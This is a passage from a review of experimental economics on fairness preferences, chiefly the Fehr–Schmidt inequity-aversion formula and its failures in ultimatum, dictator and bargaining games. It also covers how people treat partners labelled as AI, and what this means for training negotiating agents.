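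| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 of 59 | 29 of 59 | 56% | 51% |
| Contribute nothing to the common pot | β below 0.3 | 20 of 61 | 17 of 61 | 62% | 72% |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 of 61 | 21 of 61 | 49% | 66% |
| Defect against a cooperator | β below 0.3 | 20 of 61 | 38 of 61 | 57% | 62% |

For offers and contributions, the predicted totals are close to the observed ones, but the formula is often wrong about individuals. Only 18 of the 33 people predicted to offer half did so, and only 7 of the 20 predicted to contribute nothing kept all their money. The theory makes firm predictions for these two groups, but it allows the other participants more than one choice, so the scoring in the table is somewhat harsh. For example, someone with little guilt might still offer half for fear of rejection.

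Among first movers, 10 of the 30 people with low envy (α) cooperated, as did 11 of the 31 with high envy, so knowing a person's α did not help predict whether they would cooperate.

Responses to a cooperative partner followed the opposite pattern. The formula put the cutoff between defecting and cooperating at the wrong β and badly underestimated how many people would defect. But people with more guilt (a higher β) were more likely to cooperate. Sixteen of the 20 people with a β below 0.3 defected, compared with 22 of the other 41.

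The model's success at predicting groups is also less secure than it looks. Blanco and colleagues counted a prediction as consistent with the data if the difference was not statistically significant. With 61 people, a prediction of 30 cooperators passed this test when there were only 21. The model's success also depends on what participants expected of each other. If first movers had known how second movers would actually behave, the model predicts that at most nine of them would have cooperated. If contributors had known what others would put into the pot, it predicts that 20 would have contributed something, but 44 did. A stand-in for a first mover or a contributor therefore needs a model of what people expect as well as what they want.

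Noisy measurement could explain part of the model's failure to predict individuals. Each parameter came from a single list of choices, and in a group of this size a correlation is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.25. But those who repaid cooperation also tended to make higher offers in the ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.49) and contribute more to the common pot (0.41), so people were not choosing at random. About a third of participants were consistent across four choices. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half their money, while eleven did none of these things.

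Blanco and colleagues conclude that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only loosely related within a person. A high α in the ultimatum game may reflect anger at a stingy proposer, which is a poor predictor of willingness to take a risk on a stranger. They expect parameters from one game to predict behavior well only in games where the same motives dominate, and they note that such games are hard to identify in advance.

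### A few stable types

A population can be described with a few types, instead of with one average person or a separate model of everyone. Bruhin and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates each type's parameters, the share of people who belong to it, and the probability that a given person belongs to it. The researchers choose only the number of types. Three types gave the clearest classification of the 160 students in the analysis, and the types were much the same three months later. The results were less stable with two or four types.

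Roughly 40 percent of the students were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents to give another person a dollar when they were ahead of that person and 19 cents when they were behind. About half were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining tenth disliked being behind and would pay to reduce the other person's earnings. Bruhin and colleagues estimated that this group would pay 78 cents per dollar of reduction, but the α of 0.44 that Nunnari and Pozzi record for it implies about 30 cents under the formula. The analysis also allowed for people repaying kind or unkind treatment, but this usually mattered less than who was ahead.

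None of the three types was purely selfish, and none disliked inequality both when behind and when ahead, unlike the typical person in Fehr and Schmidt's model. The sample may partly explain this. Bruhin and colleagues point to a study of 3,500 people in Germany, by Kerschbamer and Müller, in which about two-thirds disliked both kinds of inequality.

The choices that produced these types mostly measured generosity, so the types are a poor basis for simulating responders. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, 90 percent of the students have a negative α and should accept any offer in an ultimatum game. If the simulated responders lacked the terms for repaying unkindness, an agent trained with them would learn to offer next to nothing.

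The types did better in the games that Bruhin and colleagues used as an out-of-sample test. The same students decided whether to repay another player's trust in ten games, and whether to reward or punish a player's earlier behaviour in two more. Predictions based on three types, with 12 parameters in total, were almost as accurate as predictions that described each student separately, with 640. They were also considerably better than predictions from demographic data and personality tests. Some predictions were clearly wrong, however. For example, the model predicted that students who disliked being behind would never repay trust, but they did so when the cost was moderate.

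In all twelve of these games, the person responds to something another player has done. The same is true of the one case in which Blanco and colleagues could predict individuals. Someone who moves last does not have to guess what the other player will do, so preferences alone are more likely to explain the choice. This suggests a fairness formula is better suited to simulating a responder than a proposer or a first mover.

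Models that include only preferences over payoffs may also be incomplete. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) adds a Kantian term, which makes people judge an action partly by what they would earn if everyone acted the same way. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma above move at the same time, and one of them gives this consideration a weight of κ and their actual earnings a weight of 1 − κ. If the other player is certain to defect, cooperating is worth 7(1 − κ) + 14κ and defecting is worth 10, so the player cooperates when κ is above 3/7. An inequity-averse player would never cooperate in this case, because it would mean both earning less and falling behind the other player.

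Van Leeuwen and Alger found two or three types of people in their experiment on social dilemmas. All the types combined some Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, being behind or both. Their 2021 draft described the types somewhat differently, with just two, one inequity-averse and one spiteful. A Kantian motive might help to explain why people who cooperated first in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues also tended to repay cooperation, a link that inequity aversion does not predict.

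### How much of behaviour is predictable

A model that is right about 60 percent of people may be poor, or it may be nearly as good as any model could be. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a measure that separates these cases. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that a model captures. In terms of prediction errors:

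completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a simple rule, such as guessing the average for everyone. The lowest achievable error is what remains when the available information is used as well as possible, and researchers can estimate it with machine learning if they have enough data. If the naive error is 4, a fairness formula reduces it to 3, and no method could get below 2, then the formula is 50 percent complete. If the lowest achievable error were 2.9, the same formula would be about 91 percent complete, and looking for a better one would gain little.

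Fudenberg and colleagues measured completeness for models of how people value lotteries, play unfamiliar games and try to produce random sequences, but not for a model of fairness. The counts from Blanco and colleagues give a rough idea of what the result might be for one. In three of the four rows in the table above, the formula was right about fewer individuals than a single guess for everyone, so its completeness at the individual level would be negative. The Zurich experiment is more encouraging, because three types predicted behaviour about as well as individual estimates did. But this shows only that three types capture most of what this formula can express, and a different formula might predict more.

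Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, described people to a language model by their levels of traits such as trust and risk aversion. This let them predict how most of these people behaved in a game that they had not used to choose the levels.

### Populations and single partners

Fehr and Charness conclude that most people have some kind of social preference and that purely self-interested people are a minority, although many questions remain open. The experiments described here support this claim about populations well. An agent that prepares only for selfish partners will be wrong about most people it meets. But the finding is not evidence for the Fehr–Schmidt formula over its rivals, and it does not give designers values of α and β that they could use in every game.

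For an agent that will deal with many strangers, a designer can build a reasonable stand-in for them by drawing simulated people from a distribution measured in the same kind of game. The draws should allow for mistakes and treat envy and guilt as unrelated unless there is evidence that they are related. If the agent proposes how to split a sum, the most important thing to measure is how many people accept each offer between about a quarter and a half of it. The best offer in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues depended on these acceptance rates, which are hard to infer from an average α.

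Much less of this applies to a single partner. If someone rejects £5 out of £20, an agent can reasonably expect the same person to reject £4 in a similar negotiation. It should not conclude that the person will refuse to make the first cooperative move or contribute little to a joint project. Assigning the person to a type would help in some situations, but the Zurich researchers had 117 choices from each student, and an agent in an ordinary negotiation might see three or four. The agent would usually do better to start with an estimate based on the population and adjust it as the partner accepts or rejects offers.

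## Experiments that hold payoffs fixed and change something else

The Fehr–Schmidt formula depends only on final payoffs, so it predicts that a person who faces the same payoffs in two situations will choose the same way in both. Researchers can test this prediction without measuring anyone's α or β. If people reliably choose differently, no fixed values of α and β can explain the difference. An agent that trains with a partner built on the formula also won't learn to respond to whatever caused the difference, because nothing in its training depends on it.

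### What else the proposer could have offered

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this with four small ultimatum games over 10 points. The proposer had at most two possible offers. One was always 8–2, with eight points for the proposer and two for the responder, and the other changed from game to game. A responder with α above 1/3 should reject 8–2 in all four games, and one with a lower α should always accept it. The rejection rate should therefore be the same in every game, but it ranged from 9 to 44 percent.

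| Alternative to 8–2 | Responders who rejected 8–2 | Proposer's average points from offering 8–2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% | 4.5 |
| 2–8 | 27% | 5.8 |
| None | 18% | 6.6 |
| 10–0 | 9% | 7.3 |

Responders seem to have judged the offer by what it revealed about the proposer. A proposer who picks 8–2 has refused to share equally if the alternative was 5–5, but has been as generous as the rules allow if it was 10–0. Intentions can't be the whole explanation, because nearly a fifth of responders rejected 8–2 even when the proposer had no choice. The obvious reason is a dislike of unequal payoffs.

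Suppose a designer measures how often people reject 8–2 when the proposer has no alternative, and trains an agent on the result. The agent learns that offering 8–2 earns more than an equal split would. When it then plays with people who know it could have offered 5–5, its average falls to 4.5 points, less than the 5 it would get by sharing equally (assuming that everyone accepts an equal split). The agent could not have learned this difference from a simulated responder with a fixed α, which responds to 8–2 the same way whether or not 5–5 was available.

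Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) later studied a game in which one player can give money to another or take it away, and the other can respond with a reward or a punishment. The first player's intentions affected both rewards and punishments. Models that combined intentions with a concern for payoffs fitted the results, but models with only one of the two did not.

### Helping people who are already ahead

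The formula assumes that people who are behind would like to reduce the other person's lead. In the ultimatum game, rejecting a low offer reduces that lead but also punishes the proposer, so either motive could explain a rejection. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, designed 29 games to separate the two motives and ran them with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley.

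In one of the Berkeley games, participants chose between $4 for each player and $4 for themselves with $7.50 for the other player. Anyone with a positive α should choose equality. That is 70 percent of people under the distribution Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, but only 31 percent of participants did so. In another game, the unequal outcome also cost the participant 25 cents, so no one with an α of zero or more should have chosen it, but half the participants in Berkeley did, as did 48 percent in a Barcelona version. They gave up a little money and ended up far behind because the other player gained so much.

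The most extreme result came from a choice in which participants could either take $2, leaving $8 for the other player, or choose nothing for both. These are the payoffs of a low ultimatum offer, but the other player had not made an offer. The 1999 distribution implies that 70 percent of people would choose nothing for both, yet none of the 36 participants did. Something about the procedure or the participants may have made rejections rare throughout, which weakens this evidence. When the other player had turned down an equal split to create the same choice, only 9 to 12 percent chose nothing, compared with the 44 percent who rejected 8–2 over 5–5 in the experiment by Falk and colleagues.

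The first player's behaviour had a much larger effect on willingness to help. In the game with the 25-cent sacrifice, half the Berkeley participants helped when the first player had made no decision. When the first player had turned down $5.50 for each of them, 18 percent helped. In Barcelona, the share fell from 48 to 7 percent. Charness and Rabin call this "concern withdrawal". Kind behaviour did not increase helping. After the first player had given up a large payoff to let the participant choose, about 38 percent made the sacrifice, slightly fewer than when the first player had made no decision. This is in some tension with the later finding that intentions matter for rewards too, so a designer should probably be less confident about simulated gratitude than about simulated resentment.

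An agent that practises with a Fehr–Schmidt partner would learn two wrong lessons from these games. It would learn not to propose deals in which a person gives up very little and someone else gains a lot, because its simulated partner always refuses them. It would also learn that turning down a fair deal does no harm when it then asks for a favour.

### The total, the poorest and the student of economics

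Experiments with three people can separate a person's concern for the total payoff from concern for whoever has least. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, asked economics students in Berlin to choose between three ways of dividing money among three people. In one game, the person choosing received 8 marks whichever division they picked, while the other two received 16 and 5, 13 and 3, or 10 and 1.

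The formula favours the last of these divisions, even though it leaves both of the other people worse off than they could be. The first division has a total shortfall of 8 and a total lead of 3, and the last has a shortfall of 2 and a lead of 7. The model requires envy to be at least as strong as guilt, so cutting the shortfall by 6 outweighs increasing the lead by 4. One student out of 30 chose the last division, and 21 chose the first. In a variant, the person choosing earned 7 marks from the first division and 9 from the last, so selfishness and inequity aversion both favoured the last. Even so, 23 out of 30 gave up two marks to choose the first.

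In another game, the person choosing was the richest of the three and received 12 marks whatever they chose. The formula favours giving the others 11 and 2 marks, because this leaves the chooser with the smallest total lead. Raising one person from 5 marks to 11 shrinks that total more than raising the other from 2 to 4. More than half the students preferred 5 and 4, apparently because this gave the poorest person the most, even though it lowered the total payout.

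An agent that used the formula to choose for the middle person in the first game would take money from both of the others and gain nothing for the person it represents. A designer who scored agents with the formula would rate that agent highest.

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that these results depended heavily on who took part. Economics students have chosen a subject that teaches from the first semester that a larger total is desirable. They repeated two of the games with other groups. In the game shown below, the person choosing gets 4 and is the poorest under every option, so concern for the poorest can't affect the choice. The other two people receive 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7.

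| Participants | Chose the largest total (14 and 5) | Chose the most equal (8 and 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin (the original experiment) | 60% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 58% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich | 25% | 54% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 53% | 31% |
| Other students and bank employees, Zurich | 33% | 52% |

Across both games, economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to choose the most equal division. Women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it. Political views made no measurable difference.

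Fehr and colleagues also disputed the statistics. Engelmann and Strobel had found that the total payoff and the lowest payoff helped to predict choices, while envy and guilt added nothing significant. But in these games the total, the person's own payoff, the envy term and the guilt term are mathematically linked, so an analyst has to drop one of them. Which one is dropped largely determines which motives appear to matter. An average also obscures any minority that chose differently. A third of the Berlin students chose equality at the expense of the total, and in Fehr and Schmidt's theory even a minority of such people can change the outcome of a bargaining or public goods game.

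The reply makes a good case that inequity aversion is common outside economics departments. But the researchers did not repeat the game in which one student in 30 chose as the formula predicted, so the reply gives no new support for the formula's prediction in that game. They accept that, to fit the results, the formula would need a curved penalty and would have to drop the assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead.

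In another experiment in the reply, economics students played an ultimatum game first, and the share choosing the largest total fell by 15 percentage points in the game shown in the table and by 25 in the other. Fehr and colleagues suspect that bargaining had led the students to see one another as opponents, though they wanted more experiments before relying on this explanation. If they are right, an agent that learned people's preferences from questions about dividing money, asked outside a negotiation, would overestimate how much inequality the same people will tolerate during one.

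### Unused options and convenient ignorance

Adding an option that a person doesn't want should not change what they choose. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to keep or share. About 70 percent of dictators gave something. Other dictators could also take $1 from the other player, and only 35 percent of them gave anything. When dictators could take up to $5, about 10 percent gave anything.

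Under the formula, dictators with β above 0.5 would give $2.50 in all three versions and the others nothing, so the share of givers should stay the same. The share probably changes because giving nothing looks mean when it is the least generous choice, but fairly decent when the dictator could have taken the other person's money. An agent whose simulated partners have a β measured in the usual dictator game would trust others too much when people can take as well as give, for instance when several people draw on a shared budget.

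Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, varied what dictators knew about the other person's payoffs. Some dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other person, and $5 each. Roughly three quarters chose $5 each. Other dictators saw only their own payoffs, $6 or $5. The other person's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking the $6 was better for both. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent did not.

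The formula predicts that everyone who would choose $5 each in the first version will click. In that version, taking $6 has a utility of 6 − 5β, so $5 each is better if β is above 0.2. In the second version, taking the $6 without looking has an expected utility of 6 − 3β. A person who looks can take the $6 when it benefits both players and choose $5 each otherwise, which has an expected utility of 5.5 − 0.5β. Looking is therefore also better if β is above 0.2. Many people seem to care more about not knowingly causing an unfair outcome than about preventing one.

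An agent trained with simulated people who always use free information might learn that, when it expects guilt to influence someone, making the facts available is enough. With real people, it would often need to state the facts directly.

### Money that someone has earned

In most of these experiments, the money came from the experimenter, and an equal split was the natural standard of fairness. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007), participants first produced the money themselves. Each person chose how much to invest and was randomly assigned a rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled the investment. Pairs then divided their combined earnings.

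Suppose Ann invests 200 and the experiment quadruples it to 800, while Bob invests 100 and has it doubled to 200. They have 1,000 to divide. A strict egalitarian would give each of them 500. Someone who thinks people should keep what they produce would give Ann 800. Someone who holds people responsible for what they chose to invest, but not for their luck, would give Ann two thirds, or about 667, because she made two thirds of the total investment. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that about 44 percent of participants held the egalitarian view, 38 percent the view based on investment and 18 percent the view based on production.

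The Fehr–Schmidt formula leaves out the last two groups, who together made up more than half the participants. An agent trained on it would treat 500 as safe, because no simulated responder refuses half. But Ann may well be insulted by the offer if she thinks she is entitled to 800. Raising her α would not fix this, because α measures how much she minds having less than Bob, and here they would get the same amount. The model needs a different reference point, and an agent would have to find out which reference point its partner uses.

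### Other societies and other words

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported ultimatum games and related experiments from 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26 percent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders accepted almost all of the low offers.

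Much of this variation fits the formula, which allows a different α and β for each society. An agent that learned its offers from American students would only need new parameters. But a textbook chapter, CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, describes a pattern that new parameters within the model's limits can't produce. In experiments in Papua New Guinea, responders commonly rejected offers of more than half. They may have disliked inequality even in their own favour, or they may have wanted to avoid the obligation that comes with a large gift. Simulated responders never refuse such offers, so an agent would learn that raising an offer always makes it safer. This is true below one half, but raising an offer beyond that could lead real people to reject it.

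Changing a game's name can change how often people cooperate. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The payoffs were identical, but about a third of players cooperated under the first name and about two thirds under the second.

Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2024), in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, reviewed many results of this kind and argued that economists should define utility over descriptions of outcomes as well as the outcomes. Calling an action "stealing" or "giving" can change how willing people are to do it when the consequences are the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, much of this effect could arise because the name also changes what players expect of each other. That explanation is less plausible in a dictator game, where the other person makes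 no decision.

If an agent only submits numbers, the designer just has to keep the wording constant, but an agent that negotiates in English chooses the wording of every offer. A partner that computes utility from the payoffs alone responds identically to a polite proposal and a rude one, so the agent gets no practice choosing between them.

### What it costs to repair the formula

Rabin proposed a theory based on intentions in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), before Fehr and Schmidt published their theory. In Rabin's model, people gain utility from being kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are not. The kindness of an offer depends on the alternatives. It is the offer minus the midpoint between the most and the least the proposer could have given, divided by the difference between those two amounts.

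For a responder who plans to accept, this score explains much of what Falk and colleagues found. When the alternative is 10–0, the responder could have received 0 or 2, so the midpoint is 1 and an 8–2 offer scores (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, which is kind. When the alternative is 5–5, the midpoint is 3.5 and the score is (2 − 3.5) / 3 = −0.5. The score is also −0.5 when the alternative is 2–8, but far fewer people rejected 8–2 in that game than in the 5–5 game. A later model by Falk and Fischbacher handles this case by combining intentions with inequity aversion. According to Charness and Rabin, people resent someone who refuses to share equally more than someone who refuses to take the smaller share.

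Rabin's original formula has no α or β to estimate, but it isn't easier to use. Its kindness scores don't grow with the amount of money at stake, so a designer would need at least one extra parameter to weigh them against earnings. The model also depends on what each player believes the other intends and expects. A simulated partner would need a way to form those beliefs, and the same game can have several equilibria depending on what the players believe.

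Charness and Rabin offer a simpler repair. In their basic model, a person gives the other player's payoff a weight of w and their own a weight of 1 − w:

U = w · (other's payoff) + (1 − w) · (own payoff)

The weight is ρ when the person is ahead and σ when the person is behind, and it falls by a fixed amount, θ, if the other player has misbehaved. The two-player Fehr–Schmidt formula is the special case in which ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0. The repair therefore adds one parameter and requires a rule for deciding what counts as misbehaviour. Letting σ be positive requires no extra parameter and accounts for people who make small sacrifices to help someone who is already ahead.

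Across the two-player games, Charness and Rabin estimated that people gave the other player's payoff a weight of about 0.42 when ahead (ρ) and 0.02 when behind (σ), and that misbehaviour by the other player lowered the weight by 0.11 (θ). Adding σ to a model that already had ρ hardly improved the fit, but adding θ clearly did. If a designer could use only two parameters for games like these, guilt (ρ) and a response to misbehaviour (θ) would be a better pair than guilt and envy (σ).

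These values would make a very poor substitute for a human responder in an ultimatum game, though. After an unfair offer, the weight for someone who is behind would be 0.02 − 0.11 = −0.09, equivalent to an α of 0.09. The simulated responder would accept any offer above about 7.5 percent of the sum, so an agent trained with it would learn to make offers that most people refuse. Like α and β, the new parameter has to be estimated from a game similar to the one the agent will play.

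Neither repair accounts for the effects of earned money, added options, avoided information or wording. Each effect would need its own addition to the model, such as a fairness ideal for every person or a penalty for looking mean. Economists have proposed models with such additions, but a stand-in that included all of them would have more parameters than anyone could estimate from a few choices. Manning and Horton (2026) similarly argue in *General Social Agents* that social scientists can rarely apply a theory to a new setting without ad hoc changes.

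### Preferences that change with experience

All of these models, including the repaired ones, treat a person's parameters as constants. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn from someone else to dislike being ahead. They recruited 200 Americans online for each of two experiments. Participants first responded to ultimatum offers that gave them between roughly 10 and 90 percent of the money. They then accepted or rejected 100 offers on behalf of another person, the "Teacher", and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they responded to offers for themselves again.

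For half the participants, the Teacher usually rejected low offers but accepted generous ones. For the other half, the Teacher also tended to reject offers that gave the Teacher much more than the proposer. In a preprint of the study, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) report that participants with the second kind of Teacher became 9 percentage points more likely to reject offers that gave them 70 percent of the money, and 12 points more likely to reject offers that gave them 90 percent. The other group showed no significant change for these offers. Both groups became 12 to 18 points more likely to reject low offers, which both Teachers usually rejected.

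In the second experiment, participants received no feedback about the most extreme offers. Those whose Teacher rejected offers of 70 percent still became more likely to reject offers of 90 percent, both for the Teacher and for themselves. They seem to have inferred a general preference instead of memorising answers.

The formula gives the same result without its limit on β. Rejecting 70 percent requires 0.7 − 0.4β to be negative, so β must be above 1.75, while rejecting 90 percent requires a β above only 1.125. Anyone who rejects 70 percent should therefore also reject 90 percent. Of the models the researchers compared, the one that best described how participants learned assumed that they gradually estimated the Teacher's α and β. The formula may therefore reasonably describe how people understand someone else's sense of fairness, even though their own can shift.

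The journal *eLife* rated the evidence for the main claims "incomplete". Its main concern was that participants might not be learning egalitarian preferences. Watching a Teacher accept generous offers could instead have made the comparison group feel less guilty about accepting them. The changes within each group count against this as a full explanation, because rejections rose in one group and did not fall significantly in the other. However, one group came to rate generous offers as less fair and the other as more fair. A group with an indifferent Teacher, or no Teacher, would have made the result easier to interpret. The study measured the change immediately afterwards, so it does not show whether the new preferences last.

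Even a temporary change matters to an agent that deals with the same person repeatedly. If people can pick up a stricter standard of fairness within a hundred decisions, an offer accepted at the start of a long negotiation may no longer be acceptable near the end. A simulated responder with a fixed α has the same threshold throughout, so an agent trained with it learns to find that threshold once and stay just above it. The agent has no reason to check whether the threshold has moved or whether its own offers helped move it.

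## Experiments on how people treat a partner they believe is a machine

Nearly all the values of α and β discussed so far come from people dealing with other people. A trained agent will often meet people who know it is a machine, and they may not treat it as fairly as they would treat a person. Researchers can test this by changing what participants believe about their partner while keeping the rules and payoffs the same.

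### One game, two labels

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested how people bargain with opponents they believe are AI, using 2,234 participants in the United States. Groups of three had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third, or all three could agree. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start and steadily lost value, so nobody gained by stalling. Each group played ten rounds, and one round, picked at random, determined each player's bonus. Every player was human, but players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI" and never saw their own label.

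In groups that contained both labels, players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| First offer from a "Human" facing one opponent of each label | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
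| First offer from an "AI" facing one opponent of each label | 3.23 points | 2.58 points |

Worse terms accounted for about 71 percent of the earnings gap, and exclusion from deals accounted for the rest. Players with the AI label earned less even when all three players agreed to the deal. A designer who checked only how often an agent reached a deal would therefore miss most of the gap. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure, women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out of deals.

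The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts no gap. It treats a player's shortfall or lead against each opponent in the same way, so giving Ann 4 points and Bob 3 has the same utility as giving Ann 3 and Bob 4, for any α and β and whatever labels Ann and Bob have. The labels were assigned at random, so the people behind them should not have differed in their own preferences either. An agent trained with this formula in place of people would not learn to expect worse terms than a person gets.

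The formula could still hold if people don't count a machine's points as anyone's earnings. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that AI players might be acting for people who had delegated their decisions, which implies that a person would get the money. The gap was £0.148 with this description and £0.160 when the instructions described independent AI agents. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers could not quite rule out an effect large enough to matter by their own standard. The instructions did not specify who would be paid, so some players may not have thought about it.

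The gap was nearly twice as large in groups with two "Humans" and one "AI" as in groups with the opposite mix, and it did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds. About 9 percent of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the AI players were machines, which probably made the measured gap slightly too small.

### Offers from a computer

Earlier studies mostly tested how people respond to offers from a computer. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept unfair ultimatum offers from a computer than from a person, and several later laboratory studies found the same. If people reject offers partly to punish the proposer, they have less reason to reject one from a program. They might then accept lower offers from an agent than a stand-in fitted to bargaining between people would.

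More recent results are less consistent. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, showed participants offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people, and found no reliable difference in acceptance. They suggest that the anonymous outline representing each human proposer provoked less anger than a real person would; in one of the earlier studies, an actor sat across from the participant. Torta and colleagues (2013) found that people rejected unfair offers from a computer more often than those from a person, and Borthakur and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result.

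In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions for real participants, who still received the money. When ChatGPT made the ultimatum offer, the average minimum that responders would accept rose from 4.12 to 4.17 out of 10. For a single responder with these thresholds, the envy parameter α would rise from about 2.3 to 2.5, but a proposer would have to give up only another 0.5% of the sum.

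In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 students in Osaka divided 100 points with another student or with the language model GPT-5.4. A responder who refused the first offer could make a counteroffer, but any points the responder won at that stage were worth only 40 percent as much. GPT-5.4 almost always opened by offering 40 points, the most a responder could get by refusing (100 × 0.4), so refusing could not bring any extra money. Responders still refused about 14 percent of the model's unfair offers (those below 50), compared with 15 percent of unfair offers from people. In the last five rounds, they were more willing to accept unfair offers from the model than from people, as in the 2003 study. Each version of the game had only 26 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

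People can also respond to a machine by choosing a different partner. In *For What It's Worth*, an experiment with 480 participants, Erlei and colleagues let responders choose whether to bargain with a person, a person with AI help or an autonomous AI. Many preferred a human opponent even when this cost them money. An agent trained with a simulated responder that can only accept or reject offers won't learn that people might pay to avoid it.

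### Who gets the machine's money

People may also treat a machine differently depending on who they think receives its earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) examined the instructions of 160 experiments with machine partners and found that 132 did not mention what happened to the machine's earnings. They varied this information in their own online experiment with 1,198 participants. Some participants chose between pairs of fixed divisions of money, and others made the same choices after their partner had moved first.

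| Partner, and who received its earnings | Generous choices | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| A machine, with earnings going to another participant | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| A machine, with earnings going to its programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| A machine, with no information given | 14.5% | about 0 |
| A machine that kept its earnings | 13.4% | about 0 |
| A machine, with earnings going to nobody | 9.4% | about 0 |

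With a β of 0.35, someone who is ahead will give up a little over 50 pence to raise the partner's earnings by £1. With a β of 0.24, they will give up about 31 pence, and with a β of zero they will give up nothing. Participants also placed more weight on a human partner's earnings after a kind move, but this effect disappeared with machines whose earnings went to nobody.

Measured envy stayed close to zero with every kind of partner. This is weak evidence that envy carries over to machines, because these participants showed hardly any envy towards people either, a common result when people choose between fixed divisions. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, however, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found less envy and less altruism when people worked with robots instead of other people.

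When participants had no information about the machine's earnings, about 42 percent of them believed that nobody received the money. Von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, and only 18 percent of them believed this. Players seem to have found it easier to be selfish if they assumed that no one would lose by it, much like the dictators who chose not to look up the other person's payoff.

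Setting the machine's payoff to zero in the formula would explain this selfishness, but not why the responders in Osaka refused some of GPT-5.4's offers even though its points paid no one. A person with payoff x would then always be ahead by x, so their utility would be x − βx = (1 − β)x. They would keep as much as possible, but they would also accept any positive offer, because they would have nobody to envy.

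Fu and colleagues also ran a version in which the machine's points could determine another participant's payment. Refusals of unfair offers fell from 14 to 2 percent. The formula predicts that refusals would stay the same or, if people had previously treated the machine's payoff as zero, become more common, because there would now be a real person to envy. Responders probably did not want to hurt a bystander who had not made the offer. The statistical test treated repeated decisions by the same 26 people as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. It does fit *Ultimatum Bargaining*, in which Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike but gave up more money when an algorithm's earnings went to a person.

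The human beneficiary had almost no effect on offers in Osaka. Participants offered 41.7 points to people, 38.2 to the machine and 38.3 to the machine when another participant might benefit. Godazgar and colleagues likewise found little difference when they described the AI as a delegate. A human beneficiary seems to matter more when people simply divide money than when they bargain over it. This may be because a bargaining offer also depends on what the proposer thinks the other side will accept.

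### Guilt, expectations and norms

At least three things could explain why people treat machines worse. They may feel less guilty about having more than a machine, which would mean a lower β. They may expect a machine to accept lower offers or cooperate less, which could change how they treat it even if their preferences stayed the same. Or they may follow a different norm, such as that a machine has no claim to an equal share. Any of these could lower an opening offer, so the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues can't distinguish between them.

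When the partner has no further move in a game, a participant's choice cannot depend on what they expect the partner to do next. Expectations therefore cannot explain the drop in β that von Schenk and colleagues measured in such choices. Dvorak and colleagues included a similar decision, in which a participant whose partner had trusted them could return up to 6 units of money. Participants returned 2.55 units on average when a person had made the decision to trust them and 2.35 when ChatGPT had.

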